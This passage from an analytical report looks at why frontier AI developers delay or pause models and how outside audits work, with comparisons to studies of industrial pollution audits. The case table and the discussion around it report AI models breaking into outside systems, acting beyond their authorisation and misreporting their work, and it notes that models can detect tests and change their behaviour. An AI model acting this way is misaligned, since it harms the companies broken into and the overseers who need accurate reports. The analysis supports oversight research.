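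He also announced several measures at Anthropic, including a decision to move the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Anthropic wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. Amodei said he would extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory. Smaller research projects continued, and UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that he acknowledged they would make up for part of the lost time.

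Anthropic also held back the general release of some advanced models until it could better detect misuse. IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* reports that the company separately limited its own staff's use of one model while tests continued. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that dozens of technical employees had already moved to safety and security projects and that more than 100 others, including senior technical leaders, were following. The company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

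The reassignments took people from the teams that pretrain models, train them with reinforcement learning, and run them, so Anthropic was reducing its capacity to build products in order to increase its safety capability. OpenAI's Superalignment team experienced roughly the opposite.

Under Anthropic's fourth measure, the company would wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable models. Safety research was exempt. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes this as part of an effort to prevent recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without human intervention. During the wait, researchers can look for faults in the new model before it passes them on to the next one.

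The effect of such a wait depends on how often a developer finishes a new model. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and its next major models on 9 November, 48 days later. If it finished a frontier model every 48 days, its researchers would go without the newest one about 29 percent of the time. They would still have the previous model, so they would lose much less than that share of their progress. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. At the same pace, a newer model would exist before anyone could use the last one for this research, a much greater sacrifice than Anthropic has made.

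On the same day, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), the essay proposes limits on how much more intelligent than people AI may become. Developers could raise these limits as they gained confidence in their safety methods. They would also have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

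OpenAI suggests setting those thresholds using perplexity alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. At a perplexity of 10, the model is on average as unsure of the next token as if it were guessing among ten equally likely ones. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that OpenAI will publish its progress on this measure even though competitors could learn from it. OpenAI also said it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrenders human control.

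That last statement is strong, but it doesn't yet commit OpenAI to much, because the essay proposes principles for shared standards without setting a level of perplexity at which OpenAI would stop on its own. The essay cites the September pause as a safety decision OpenAI made without knowing whether rivals followed comparable standards. That pause is therefore better evidence of OpenAI's willingness to pause than what the essay says about future pauses.

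### The cases side by side

| Case | Finding or trigger | Did a commitment require restraint? | What the developer gave up | Duration | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Staff warned about biological weapons | Yes, if the model needed ASL-3 safeguards | An earlier launch in a close race | Almost a week | Tests found less danger than feared |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Strong hacking skills | No threshold in the main policy | General sales and part of a lead | February to June 2026 | Public release of a safeguarded model |
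| Limits on military use | Pentagon demanded all lawful uses | Yes, published limits on use | Federal business, including a $200M contract | No fixed end | Early court rulings were split |
| OpenAI's August training pause | Hugging Face breach and early findings on Astra | Partly | Two weeks of training and a delay to its largest run | Two weeks, with the largest run held until 28 August | Tighter security and monitoring |
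| Astra development | Possible Critical hacking capability | Yes, the Preparedness Framework | Development time | Under four weeks | OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient |
| OpenAI's September training pause | A model reached an outside chatbot | No specific published rule | Training time for its most powerful models | No date set in advance | Condition was confidence in a fix |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Acted beyond its authorisation and misreported its work | Only an unpublished standard | An October launch | At most seven weeks | Release of GPT-6.2 Astra |
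| Gemini 4 Argon | Unclear | Unclear | Some early sales | Probably a few weeks | Wider rollout |
| Anthropic's next model | A higher standard for security and alignment | No | At least six weeks of pretraining | November to at least January | Anthropic's judgement of its progress |

In four of the nine cases, a published commitment required at least some of the restraint. In the other five, the developer went beyond its published rules or followed a standard that outsiders couldn't check. Developers therefore seem more willing to hold back than their compliance alone would suggest, but they prefer to do it on terms they can change.

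### What a delay costs

Anthropic's prospectus, which it had to file before selling shares to the public, suggests how holding back could hurt its business. Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, describe a draft they read in September. In it, Anthropic linked customers' use of Claude, and therefore its revenue, to new models, and described continuous releases as inherent to staying at the frontier. In the version filed in October, it warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue.

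A rough calculation shows how large the loss could be. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8B, 45 percent more than in the quarter before. Suppose that all this growth depends on new models and that a six-week delay pushes the whole curve back by six weeks out of a quarter's 13. Revenue in a quarter of that size would then be lower by

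$16.8B × (1 − 1.45^(−6/13)) ≈ $2.6B

That is almost nine times the $300M assumed in the earlier example of a six-week delay, and the loss would recur every quarter until Anthropic caught up. The real loss is probably smaller, because some growth comes from existing models and the smaller research projects make up some of the lost time. It could be larger if customers switched to a rival permanently.

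METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast in 2026 as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report. At that rate, a six-week delay in 2026 loses as much progress as a 12-week delay would have in 2025. Amodei pointed out that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

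We can infer almost nothing about what the delay cost from the 15.9 percent rise in Anthropic's share price on the day of the essay. Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day because MSCI was adding it to its global indexes. In October, the prospectus had also disclosed a pretraining delay of more than a month, so investors should already have allowed for most of it.

Warnings in a prospectus should also be discounted somewhat. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* points out that companies routinely list many risks before they go public. A company can be sued over a risk it left out but rarely gets into trouble for listing too many. However, a false statement about a delay would carry legal risk, so the prospectus is better evidence than the essay that Anthropic postponed something.

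### Three explanations of restraint

Developers may have held back because better evaluations revealed problems they would otherwise have missed. This explanation fits GPT-6.1 Astra, Claude Mythos Preview and the hold on Astra, where the developer found something worrying in its own model. In the earlier decision rule, this means the evaluations raised *p*, the estimated chance of harm, until waiting looked better than releasing. If this usually happens, safety capability does make developers hold back more often.

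Evaluations can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI responded differently to worrying results at different times. In February it released GPT-5.3-Codex, although it couldn't rule out that the model had High cybersecurity capability and its misalignment monitoring fell short of its own standard. In August it suspended work on Astra. The possible danger was greater the second time, and OpenAI's rule for Critical models was clearer. But the Hugging Face breach also came in between.

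The second explanation is that public incidents forced developers to act. EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate* reports that OpenAI gave two reasons for the August pause, the breach and the preliminary findings about Astra. If OpenAI paused training in July, before it had the results on Astra, the breach alone was enough to prompt the pause. But OpenAI declined to say when the slowdown began, according to The Insider.

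By then, more than 1,000 technology workers had signed a petition for a coordinated slowdown, and Senator Bernie Sanders had written to the heads of the leading developers, asking them to stop. This public pressure raised *r*, the reputation a developer stood to lose by carrying on as before.

Yet similar incidents didn't always lead to similar restraint. KTVU lists break-ins by models from Anthropic, Google and Meta as well. Google's model broke into three companies' systems in May, and Google disclosed this in September after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal. It then released its four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks. Google's break-ins were smaller than the attack on Hugging Face and may have needed less of a response. Still, an incident was evidently neither enough to slow a developer down nor necessary, since Anthropic delayed Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Mythos before any of these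 break-ins became public.

Alternatively, the developers may have lost little revenue by holding back because they had other models to sell. OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic released two new models three weeks before it announced its training delay. But a leading developer nearly always has an older model on sale, so this can't explain why it delays one model and releases the next. It can help explain why the developers could afford the delays, and it is most convincing where the delayed model was only a modest improvement, as GPT-6.1 Astra may have been.

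The best explanation probably combines all three. Evaluations gave developers a reason to stop, public incidents made ignoring that reason more damaging, and existing products limited the losses from stopping. None of the three explains the Pentagon dispute well. No evaluation or public accident prompted Anthropic's refusal, and Anthropic could not offer a substitute because the Pentagon was demanding the uses that Anthropic had ruled out.

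Safety capability also affected how long developers held back. The model delays that have ended did so when the developer finished a test, fixed a fault or installed a safeguard, and none lasted longer than about four months. A developer that is better at safety might therefore delay more often, because it finds more problems, but for less time, because it solves them faster. No developer has yet publicly held back a finished frontier model for years because it did not know how to make it safe.

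### The critics' case

Some critics think the calls for a slowdown serve the companies that make them. In September, Amodei's first essay on the subject, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), argued that developers must improve their models more slowly. Anthropic released a new version of Opus ten days later. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that some saw the essay as a marketing ploy before Anthropic's share sale, though he takes Amodei at his word.

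Tech Trenches objects that outsiders can't check the November delay either. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule. Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is sufficient, and it also decides what counts as safety research under the 14-day rule. The products that would bring in revenue that quarter still arrived on time.

An earlier Tech Trenches article, *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, notes that Anthropic made its pause commitment when it was worth about $4B and dropped it at $380B, less than two weeks after closing a $30B investment round. The article doesn't claim that the rise in value caused Anthropic to drop the commitment, but the timing is consistent with the theory that a promise becomes harder to keep as the revenue at stake grows.

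Mowshowitz reaches a similar conclusion from the prospectus. He thinks it plays down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and he takes it to mean that Anthropic will not slow frontier AI development on its own. He also thinks Anthropic's core business plan depends on AI that improves AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. If he is right, the 14-day wait restricts work that is central to Anthropic's business, so even a short wait is meaningful, but a much longer one is unlikely unless the law requires it of everyone.

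Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, has different objections to Amodei's plan. Freedom Bunker quotes him calling it "Skynet with a press office", after the AI that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. He argues that rules for companies that can afford large legal teams would let established developers shape the regulations and keep newcomers out. He also says Amodei spends pages on controlling AI and none on controlling the officials who would have the power to shut it down.

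Anthropic replies that its proposals apply only to the most advanced models, so they would restrain the largest companies and favour smaller ones. This is a good answer for the many start-ups that build products on other companies' models. It is less reassuring for a company that hopes to train a frontier model itself, because the rules would start to apply to it just as it became a serious competitor.

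A developer's support for regulation is hard to interpret because a careful company and a purely selfish one could both want the same law. A waiting period for all developers reduces what a careful developer loses by waiting, but it may also protect a leading developer from rivals that are catching up. The details of the proposal are more revealing. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as opposing any weakening of developers' existing liability for harm and wanting states to stay free to pass stricter rules in most areas. Both positions would leave Anthropic more exposed to lawsuits and fines than it needs to be, which suggests it wants more than protection from competitors. But the legislation is still an outline, so supporting it has required little sacrifice so far.

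## What outside checks change: studies of older industries and the new AI audits

Critics of Anthropic's November delay object that nobody outside the company can check it. An external audit of whether a developer did what its commitments require would meet that objection. It is less clear whether audits would also lead developers to keep more of their commitments, because nobody has compared similar AI developers with and without an auditor.

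Researchers have made such comparisons among industrial polluters, who also promise to limit a harm that falls mostly on other people. Three of these studies cover voluntary promises without penalties, promises overseen by a regulator, and audits by inspectors the polluter can't choose.

### Chemical firms that promised to do better

The American chemical industry's reputation declined sharply after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. The share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. In 1989 the industry's main trade association created Responsible Care, a programme of ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices, and required every member to adopt it.

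Responsible Care had much in common with today's AI safety frameworks. Members set their own targets, and the pollution code called for an "ongoing reduction" of waste but set no amount. Each company assessed its own progress once a year. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

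In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) tested whether members of the programme cleaned up faster than other chemical firms. They followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Of these firms, 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. American law requires such facilities to report their toxic emissions, so the researchers could add up each facility's emissions of 246 chemicals, weighted by toxicity. They then estimated what a facility of a given size and type would normally emit, and measured how far each one was above or below that figure.

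Members of the programme improved more slowly than non-members, by about 0.045 standard deviations a year. The difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers compared each firm only with itself over time, but that method can detect an effect only in firms that joined or left during the study. The results suggest that the programme didn't speed up improvement, but it's less certain that the programme slowed it.

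A before-and-after comparison of members alone would have been a misleading test of Responsible Care. The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, but after 1990 the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and only about 2 points among members. AI developers have also added safeguards since they began publishing frameworks, but without a comparison group, we can't tell how many they would have added anyway.

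The firms that joined were larger and better known than those that did not, and they polluted more than other firms of their size and type. King and Lenox suggest that membership gave poor performers a "smoke screen", because after an accident a company could point to the programme as proof that it had taken care. This works only while outsiders cannot easily see how each member behaves.

They contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that American nuclear companies set up after the Three Mile Island accident. The political scientist Joseph Rees judged that the institute had greatly reduced the risk of accidents. It had fewer members than Responsible Care, its members competed less with one another, and it was backed by a federal regulator. The institute twice gave the regulator its assessment of a member, and in one case the regulator ordered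 a shutdown.

King later wrote in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that effective programmes discipline their members through pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation. The more successful ones often have third parties check compliance. Responsible Care was moving towards third-party checks when King and Lenox finished their study.

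### Promises under a regulator's eye

Some firms that promise to police themselves do improve. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examines which ones, using data on American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and also when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions.

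Facilities with a poor record of obeying the law were significantly less likely to keep their promises. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can build on an organisation's existing wish to behave well, but can't replace enforcement that relies on deterrence.

Regulators don't choose whom to watch at random, so some other difference between the facilities could explain part of this result. But the result fits the earlier decision rule. A developer loses less by waiting if someone is also watching its rivals, because they are then less likely to use the delay to overtake it. The result about poor compliers is discouraging for AI, since it suggests that voluntary commitments have the least effect on the companies that most need to change.

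### The auditors of Gujarat

The strongest evidence comes from a randomised experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 a court order there has required plants with high pollution potential to commission a yearly audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the pollution and reported to the plant and the state regulator.

The court had included safeguards. Auditors needed relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years. They could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and they could lose their certificate for inaccurate reports. Still, everyone involved agreed that the reports were unreliable. A thorough audit of a textile plant would have cost about $850, but plants that reported paying for one paid about $510 on average, and some auditors offered a report for $200 to $300. At those prices,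 many auditors could not have been taking all the required samples.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, took all 473 plants in two regions that were subject to these audits and randomly assigned about half of them to a new system for two years. It differed from the old one in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
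- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the work.
- Independent engineers repeated 20 percent of the auditors' measurements without warning.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched those of the engineers.

The researchers also had engineers repeat measurements at some plants under the old system. In 29 percent of cases, the auditor had lied, reporting a reading within the legal limit when the true figure was above it. For soot and dust from boiler chimneys, 73 percent of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, compared with 19 percent of the engineers' readings.

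Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully for the plants that the researchers had assigned to them than for the plants that had hired them. So the drop didn't happen because the researchers had found more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audit, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the plants with the new audits, and the dirtiest plants had improved the most. One measure of organic waste in the water fell by half. Average soot and dust fell from over 250 parts per million to under 200, but the limit was 150, so the typical plant still broke the rule.

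This result helps separate ability from willingness. According to Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues' longer report, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, many plants already had equipment for treating their waste. Anecdotally, they had installed it under pressure from the regulator but left it switched off, because polluting was so cheap that even the small expense of running it wasn't worthwhile. Because the researchers assigned plants at random, the two groups should have had similar equipment at the start. The researchers also found no significant difference in spending on pollution control afterwards, although those figures were imprecise. Many of the plants therefore probably cut pollution with equipment they already owned, once an auditor they couldn't dismiss was reporting on them.

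The researchers also tested a simpler remedy, sending government inspectors more often. In a larger sample of 961 plants, they raised inspections for half of them from 1.4 to 3.1 a year. The regulator then cited those plants for more than twice as many violations, but it didn't impose significantly more of the expensive penalties, such as cutting off their electricity. Pollution fell by an estimated 0.10 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a fall of 0.26 to a rise of 0.06. These results were preliminary, and they don't rule out a useful effect. The researchers attributed the lack of a clear reduction to the several steps that still separated an inspection from a punishment.

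The audits may have worked better because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants with very high readings, and honest audits identified those plants. We can't tell which of the four changes mattered most, since every plant in the new system received all of them. There is weaker, non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped on its own. 3ie, which helped fund the research, reported that Gujarat's regulator was changing its rules to make audits independent.

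### How far the results carry over to AI

Pollution is much easier to check than the risk from an AI model. Two teams that sample the same chimney a week apart should get similar readings, but two teams that test whether a model could help a terrorist may use different methods and reach different answers. Both answers may also be wrong if the model detects the test and behaves differently. Auditors have no known true value to check their results against, so an honest auditor could still be wrong.

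But auditing commitments is easier than auditing risk. Someone with access to the records can determine whether a developer finished its evaluations before a release, whether the required filter was running and who approved an exception. An outsider can also repeat the test for the few commitments that include a number. For xAI's commitment, a second team could run the same honesty benchmark on the same model.

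In Gujarat, the cluster of readings just below the limit was obvious because there were hundreds of plants. That warning sign would be invisible in AI. xAI later reported a dishonesty rate of 49 percent for a model, just under its limit of 50 percent, and one reading isn't enough to tell whether that was a coincidence, good engineering or a convenient choice of test.

Having few clients also makes an auditor more dependent on each one. In Gujarat, an audit team could take on up to 15 plants a year, so losing one client cut a fully booked team's work by about 7 percent. An AI auditor with four clients of equal size would lose a quarter of its work. If auditors would make a report more favorable to keep a client that provides 7 percent of their work, they would have more reason to do so for one that provides a quarter.

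A lottery can assign auditors to six developers as easily as to 473 plants, but six developers are too few to measure precisely whether the lottery worked.

Responsible Care's failure is all the more relevant to AI because a safety programme that hid poor performance would be even harder to detect there. King and Lenox could judge the chemical industry's programme because a law forced companies to publish their emissions, but there is no equivalent public record of how often a developer's models came close to causing serious harm. Frontier AI resembles nuclear power in having few companies, which helped the nuclear industry regulate itself. But AI developers compete more intensely, and no regulator can shut one down after an adverse report.

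### Reviews that developers commission themselves

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) describes how an outside body could check whether a developer follows its own safety framework. The paper distinguishes this from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework would keep people safe if the developer followed it. When the paper was written, Anthropic and G42, a company in Abu Dhabi, had committed to compliance reviews.

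Finding a reviewer with the right skills is difficult. The four largest accounting firms have long experience with compliance work and confidential information but know little about frontier AI. Specialist evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research know the models but have never done a compliance review. Homewood and colleagues therefore suggest that an accounting firm and an evaluator could work together.

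Reviews could vary widely in depth. In the minimal version, an accounting firm would read the company's public documents and organisation charts. The developer would announce the review but delay nothing, whatever the reviewer found. In the most thorough version, an accounting firm and AI experts would examine internal reports, interview staff and inspect the technical systems every year. The developer would publish a summary and put off certain actions until it complied in the most important areas. Only the delay amounts to enforcement, because the developer gives something up.

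The reviews that Homewood and colleagues describe are voluntary, so the developer picks and pays the reviewer, as the plants in Gujarat did with their auditors. Homewood and colleagues recognise this conflict of interest and recommend a reviewer that doesn't also sell the developer consulting or model evaluations. This would rule out some of the evaluators who know the models best. They also note that companies tend to seek auditors with good reputations, which gives auditors a reason to be honest. Gujarat provides some evidence against relying on this. Many of the auditors the regulator considered most reputable had scaled back or closed their audit business because they couldn't produce accurate reports at a profit.

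A reviewer also depends on what employees say. Staff who own shares may keep quiet about a problem because a release would make everyone at the company richer, or because they fear that a written admission will be used in a lawsuit. But some employees tell an outside reviewer things they haven't told their managers.

Developers reasonably worry that giving outsiders access will weaken their security. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. In one case, a person who had found a weakness during a review of cloud security later used it to reach sensitive data at the bank Capital One. A developer can limit the risk by recording which files a reviewer opens and keeping the most sensitive ones on its premises. Expense is a weaker objection for the largest companies. A hypothetical $5M review would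 cost a developer with sales of $40B a year little more than an hour of revenue.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed a voluntary, legally non-binding accord with President Trump that calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee. The White House announced deadlines on 3 December (CNA, 2026), after officials met with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI.

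By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety". By then, it is also to announce how it will introduce controls that keep its models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it "will aim" to have an independent committee of its board review whether it has complied with the accord.

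The auditors will therefore start work up to a month before the companies must have the minimum standards they will be audited against. An auditor that starts early could help make the standards clear enough to check, but it could also end up approving whatever its client writes.

The accord's outside auditor has more in common with the auditors who misreported pollution in Gujarat than with those who told the truth:

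| Arrangement | Who picks the auditor | Who pays | Who receives the findings | What can follow a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary audit in Gujarat | The plant | The plant | The plant and the regulator | Fines, closure, loss of water and power |
| Audit in the Gujarat experiment | A lottery | A central fund | The plant and the regulator | The same penalties |
| Voluntary compliance review | The developer | The developer | Whoever the developer decides to tell | Whatever the developer decides |
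| White House accord | The developer | Presumably the developer | No duty to publish in the December deadlines | No legal penalty |

The companies could fix the first two weaknesses without any new law. The six signatories could pay into a common fund and let a third party assign auditors at random. No company could then choose a lenient auditor, and each would know that its rivals faced the same scrutiny.

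The accord would still raise what a developer could expect to lose by breaking its commitments, though nobody can estimate by how much yet. A board committee that receives a bad report can no longer say it didn't know, and directors who ignore a written warning may have to explain themselves to shareholders or a court.

### Evaluators inside the company and audits required by law

In September, Anthropic promised to let third-party evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. OpenAI had started to do so by 19 November, when Zvi Mowshowitz referred to its "new somewhat embedded evaluators". His "somewhat" suggests that he thought they were not fully embedded.

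An evaluator embedded at a developer could keep a record that outside watchdogs lack, listing every release to which a rule applied, including those the developer quietly delayed. If the developer interpreted a rule narrowly, the evaluator could also find out before the model went on sale, when the developer could still change its mind.

Working so closely with a developer could make evaluators less impartial. Duflo and colleagues cite research by the psychologist Max Bazerman and others which suggests that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The Gujarat results are more encouraging, because auditors became more honest when their incentives changed. But those auditors spent only about three days a year at each plant, whereas an embedded evaluator might spend months with the same engineers.

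Evaluators' independence therefore depends largely on their contracts. An evaluator whom the developer can dismiss at will, and who needs its permission to publish, has better access than Gujarat's auditors had under the old system but the same incentives. An evaluator who serves a fixed term, is paid from a common fund and can report a breach to a regulator is in a much stronger position. Neither could stop a release unless the developer had given up the power to overrule them.

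Illinois will require audits by law from 2028. A developer won't be able to skip one because the timing is inconvenient, and competitors large enough to be covered will face the same duty. But Gujarat's old audits were also compulsory, and auditors falsely reported 29 percent of the readings as legal. A legal requirement guarantees that an auditor writes a report, but the report's honesty depends on who can hire and fire the auditor. If Illinois lets developers hire and fire their own auditors, the state will need some way to repeat a sample of the auditors' work.

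### What a breach costs

Honest audits reduced pollution in Gujarat because the regulator could close a plant. Under California's Senate Bill 53, an AI developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of at most $1M per violation. A developer with an annual revenue run rate of $40B takes in that amount in about 13 minutes, and Anthropic, at its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, takes it in in about eight minutes.

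Even if a court treated every day of a six-week breach as a separate violation, the maximum penalty would be $42M, far short of the $290M needed in the earlier example. The expected penalty would be lower still, because the state might not discover the breach or might fail to prove it.

The European rule that led OpenAI to watermark its text carries a maximum fine of 3 percent of worldwide turnover. For a developer with annual revenue of $40B, that is $1.2B, or about 11 days of revenue. This is 1,200 times the maximum fine in California for a single breach of the developer's catastrophic-risk framework.

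A small fine can matter if the finding behind it hurts the developer more than paying the fine does. A ruling that a developer broke its own safety rules could help victims sue, put off business customers and persuade legislators to act. Gallagher thinks the penalty does little to deter companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and she is clearly right if only the money is considered. The penalty is probably useful mainly because it gives the state a reason to investigate and publish what it finds.

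### Who writes the rules

Even an independent auditor backed by severe penalties can only check a developer against existing rules. Gallagher argues that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed its compliance framework, because Anthropic designed the framework to be easy to pass. She is guessing about Anthropic's motive, but whatever the motive, a developer with a vague enough framework will pass an honest audit almost regardless of what it does.

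Homewood and colleagues raise the same difficulty. If a commitment is vague, the reviewer must either invent a stricter meaning or report that it can't tell whether the company complied. They propose that reviewers list commitments that are too vague to check, so that the developer can rewrite them. The list would at least show which commitments are vague, and a developer that received the same list two years in a row could be asked why it hadn't rewritten them.

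There is still a serious case for letting developers write their own rules. Dean Ball, a policy analyst whose argument Gallagher summarises, suggests that Senate Bill 53's lack of prescriptive rules may be a strength. He thinks the technology is changing too fast for legislators to know the best standards, and that the people who build it should take the lead. Anthropic's trouble with its scaling buffer supports his view. If a law had fixed that requirement in 2023, developers might still be spending time on it.

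Self-regulation also has support at the federal level. The White House and leading developers released a voluntary document, and Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes it as a path towards a standard for self-regulation. He calls it "in many ways a positive step" but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

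Ball's argument supports letting developers choose the content of technical standards more than it supports letting them rewrite those standards at will. A law could let each developer choose its own thresholds and tests but hold it to the version in force when it began training a model. The developer could improve the rules for its next model at any time, but it couldn't loosen them for a finished model that had failed. An auditor would also know which version to apply. Developers might respond by promising less from the start, so the law would also need to require some minimum content.

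Gallagher would prefer that companies not write the rules at all. In American accounting, an independent nonprofit board sets the standards under the supervision of a federal regulator, so companies can't write the rules their auditors apply. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a similar system for AI. The government would decide what outcomes it wanted, and competing government-licensed private bodies would develop the technical methods for achieving them. No such body exists for AI. In March 2026 the White House recommended overriding state AI laws without proposing any federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent checks.

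Accounting has solved only half of the problem, because companies can't write the standards but still choose and pay their auditors. Duflo and colleagues note that after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, three former heads of the American securities regulator supported requiring companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't adopt the idea. The researchers knew of no reform that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors. Competition between licensed AI regulators could create the same conflict of interest if developers could choose the most lenient one, so the government would have to be willing to withdraw licences from regulators that attracted clients by being lenient.
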